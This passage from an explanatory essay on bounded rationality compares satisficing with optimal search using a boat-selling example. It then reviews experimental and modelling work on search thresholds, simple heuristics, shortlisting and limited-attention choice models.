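She should accept the first offer of at least 0.8. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 would do exactly the same.

| Standard | Average accepted offer | Average number of showings | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.75 |

A satisficer who gets the standard slightly wrong loses little. Any standard between 0.6 and 0.9 yields at least 0.75.

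However, calculating r requires the distribution of offers, which Simon's agent doesn't know, and she may not be able to solve for r even if she did. Suppose the offers actually range only from 0 to 0.5. The best standard is then about 0.36, and a captain who holds out for 0.8 never sells. If she starts at 0.8 and lowers her standard by 0.05 after each offer she refuses, she averages about 0.20, compared with about 0.36 under the best standard. In the original market the same rule averages about 0.77, only 0.03 less than the best standard, and it protects her from searching forever if she has misjudged the market.

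Simon himself worked out the best standards for a seller with a deadline. Each day, the seller should accept any price higher than the one she can expect if she waits. If she receives one offer a day between 0 and 1, at no cost, and must sell by the fourth day, her standards are about 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50 on the first three days, and on the last day she accepts any offer. She can apply a standard by looking only at today's offer, but Simon pointed out that she needs almost complete information about the distribution of offers on every later day to calculate it. He thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust.

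### Maximising under constraints, or following a procedure

In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated search as a balance between the cost of looking and the expected gain. Many economists have since treated all bounded rationality as maximisation under extra constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kenneth Arrow's claim that boundedly rational procedures are "fully optimal" once we account for the cost of computation. On this view, the captain needn't solve any equations and may have arrived at 0.8 by habit. Milton Friedman had defended theories on which people behave *as if* they maximised, whatever goes on in their heads.

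The main advantage of this approach is that it explains where the standard comes from. If the cost of showing the boat rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the best standard falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A theory that just gives the captain an aspiration level doesn't predict how that level will change, and someone who can choose the level after seeing the sale can explain any sale.

Simon replied that agents don't generally know what it takes to find further options, or how to weigh one goal against another. To calculate how long to keep searching, they would first have to estimate these things, which starts the regress of decisions about how to decide. For Simon, Selten and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the theory is the procedure itself, so it has to specify which options the agent examines, in what order, and what makes her stop.

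The two sides needn't disagree about a problem as fully specified as the boat sale. Simon even allowed that the way people adjust their aspiration levels might be rational in some wider sense. The dispute matters most for prediction, and there the two approaches differ in at least three ways when the agent knows the distribution of offers:

- *Past luck.* A run of bad offers doesn't change what the captain can expect from the next one, so a maximiser keeps her standard while a satisficer lowers it.
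- *The number of options.* If a maximiser can go back to earlier options, she uses the same standard whether one option remains or thirty. A satisficer may aim higher when there is more to choose from.
- *The value of continuing.* If further search becomes less likely to pay, a maximiser lowers her standard at once. A satisficer may stick to a familiar rule.

A falling standard doesn't by itself rule out maximising, because a maximiser also lowers her standard if she faces a deadline or is still learning what offers to expect. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, ruled out the deadline explanation by keeping conditions the same throughout their experiment, so that the wage at which a subject should have accepted a job was constant. The lowest wage that subjects would accept still fell sharply over time. One explanation they investigated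 was that people respond to the search costs they have already incurred, even though these don't affect what further search will bring.

### Searching through sums

Dean (2017) explains in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that testing satisficing requires evidence about an agent's search, because her final choices alone can't rule it out. If her standard is low enough, she takes the first option she sees, so an observer can fit any pattern of choices by assuming a suitable search order.

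In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) obtained such evidence from students who chose among sums of money. Each option was a calculation written out in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, and the screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. The students had seen a graph of how the values were distributed, so they had some of the information that Simon's agent lacks. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in nearly 38% of rounds and lost $3.12 on average as a result.

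| Number of options | Best option missed, short sums | Best option missed, long sums | Estimated standard, short sums | Estimated standard, long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $11.73 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $16.38 | $10.39 |

In a second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 rounds, the computer paid out whichever option a student had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found selected. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) shows that if people examine options one at a time and understand each before moving on, every new selection must be worth at least as much as the last. Students broke this condition in only about 10% of rounds.

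Students also tended to stop searching once they found an option above a threshold value. Caplin and colleagues estimated one threshold for each combination of set size and length of sum. These thresholds correctly described between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% by chance. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted badly, because students who found a good option early stopped early.

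So far this fits optimal search as well as satisficing. The standards were lower for long sums, which take more effort to check, as both theories predict. But they also rose with the number of options, which doesn't affect the optimal standard. If students value money in proportion to its amount, their standards for short sums would be optimal only if checking an option cost about 32 cents in a set of 10 and 6 cents in a set of 40, although the sums were equally hard.

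In the second experiment, further search became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on, so the optimal standard fell. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' standards fell during a round, but some evidence that they were lower overall than in the first experiment, as optimal search predicts. The students seem to have adjusted to their circumstances with a rough rule that worked tolerably well, without recalculating during the round.

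### Simple heuristics against regression

Gigerenzer and his colleagues study procedures that ignore some of the available information. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger using three *cues*, namely whether each city is a capital, has a university and has a professional football team. The *take-the-best* heuristic checks the cues in order of reliability and picks the city favoured by the first cue on which they differ. *Tallying* picks the city with more cues in its favour, regardless of how reliable the cues are. If being a capital is the most reliable cue, take-the-best picks a capital with no university or team over a city that has both but isn't a capital, while tallying makes the opposite choice.

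Linear regression uses every cue and gives each the weight that best fits the known cases. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the three methods on many sets of real data in 1999. They tested each method on cases it hadn't used to set its weights or order its cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both heuristics predicted new cases better than regression, especially when there were few known cases. Take-the-best checked fewer than three cues on average.

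Regression can do worse than tallying because it also fits random variation in the sample. Suppose the best weight for a cue is 0.8. Tallying always uses 1, so its squared error is 0.04 at any sample size. If the regression estimates are right on average but have a variance of 1/n in a sample of n cities, their average squared error is 0.1 with 10 cities and 0.01 with 100. Tallying is therefore more accurate with fewer than 25 cities and regression with more.

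This is good evidence that simpler methods need not sacrifice accuracy, but much weaker evidence against maximisation. Someone who expected the weight to be close to 1 could include that expectation in her prior probabilities, and Bayes' rule would then keep her estimate near 1 until she had enough data. Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues also found that standard machine learning methods, which the 1999 comparison had left out, did as well as take-the-best. And take-the-best is quick only after someone has ranked the cues by reliability. Counting the cues it uses leaves out the data and effort needed to rank them.

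The heuristics also have to suit the problem. Later work found that no simple linear rule predicted well on every standard data set, though at least one simple rule did for almost every set. A person who relies on heuristics therefore needs a way to pick the right one.

### Shortlisting and limited attention

Other theorists have kept preferences but put them inside a two-stage procedure. In *shortlisting*, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007, the agent first rejects every option that another available option beats on one criterion. She then uses a second criterion to choose from the rest.

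Suppose the captain is buying an engine. Tests show that engine B is more reliable than engine C, but nobody has tested engine A against either. C is the cheapest, then A, then B. She first rejects any engine that tests show is less reliable than another on offer, then buys the cheapest one left.

| Engines on offer | Rejected as less reliable | Engine bought |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | A |
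| B and C | C | B |
| A and C | None | C |
| A, B and C | C | A |

No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give A a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

In the *limited attention* model, published by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues in 2012, the agent has a single complete ranking but may overlook some options. The model's only condition on her attention is that removing an option she has overlooked doesn't change which others she considers. This model permits the same four purchases. Suppose the captain ranks A above B and B above C, but finds out about A only from B's dealer. When the choice is between A and C, she never hears of A and buys C. Otherwise she buys the best engine on offer.

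A variant called *overwhelming choice*, meant for people who overlook options because there are too many, uses a different condition on attention. If the agent notices an option on a large menu, she must also notice it on every smaller menu that contains it. This variant also permits the four purchases, but it can explain them by a ranking in which A comes last. The captain then buys A from the full set only because she notices nothing else. An adviser who knew only her purchases therefore couldn't tell whether A was her favourite engine or her least favourite.

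### How well the models fit

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, measured this ambiguity using constraint programming, which rules out whole groups of possibilities by logical inference instead of checking each one. For a cycle like the captain's, they found 12 pairs of criteria that fit under shortlisting, 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention under limited attention, and 6 under overwhelming choice.

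Akgün and Gerasimou then applied the models to two experiments that Manzini had run with members of a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from every menu of two or more dresses from a set of four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 possible menus drawn from a set of five ponchos. Ordinary utility maximisation fitted every choice made by 70% of the people in the first experiment and 50% in the second. That left 82 and 167 people for the other models to explain. Akgün and Gerasimou also simulated 10,000 people choosing at random from each set of menus.

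| Model | Dresses, knitters | Dresses, random choices | Ponchos, knitters | Ponchos, random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

The limited attention model fits nearly everyone, but in the poncho experiment it also fits every simulated person choosing at random, so its good fit there is no evidence for it. Because the knitters had made no choices from menus of three ponchos, the model allowed almost any assumption about what they noticed. Shortlisting fits few people but is much less likely to fit by accident. Overwhelming choice falls between the two and does best in the poncho experiment on Akgün and Gerasimou's main measure, which is the share of real people a model fits minus the share of simulated people it fits.

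Akgün and Gerasimou also asked how close the same 82 and 167 people came to ordinary maximisation. Changing a single choice would make 68% of people in the dress experiment perfect maximisers, and changing one or two would make 80% of those in the poncho experiment perfect maximisers. People who choose at random rarely come so close. These near fits usually implied a single ranking of the dresses or ponchos, whereas a perfect fit under limited attention left an average of about 1,900 explanations for each person in the dress experiment. About eight remained even after Akgün and Gerasimou discarded every explanation that assumed less attention than necessary. For most of these knitters, a stable ranking with one or two slips seems a better explanation than any of the three procedures.
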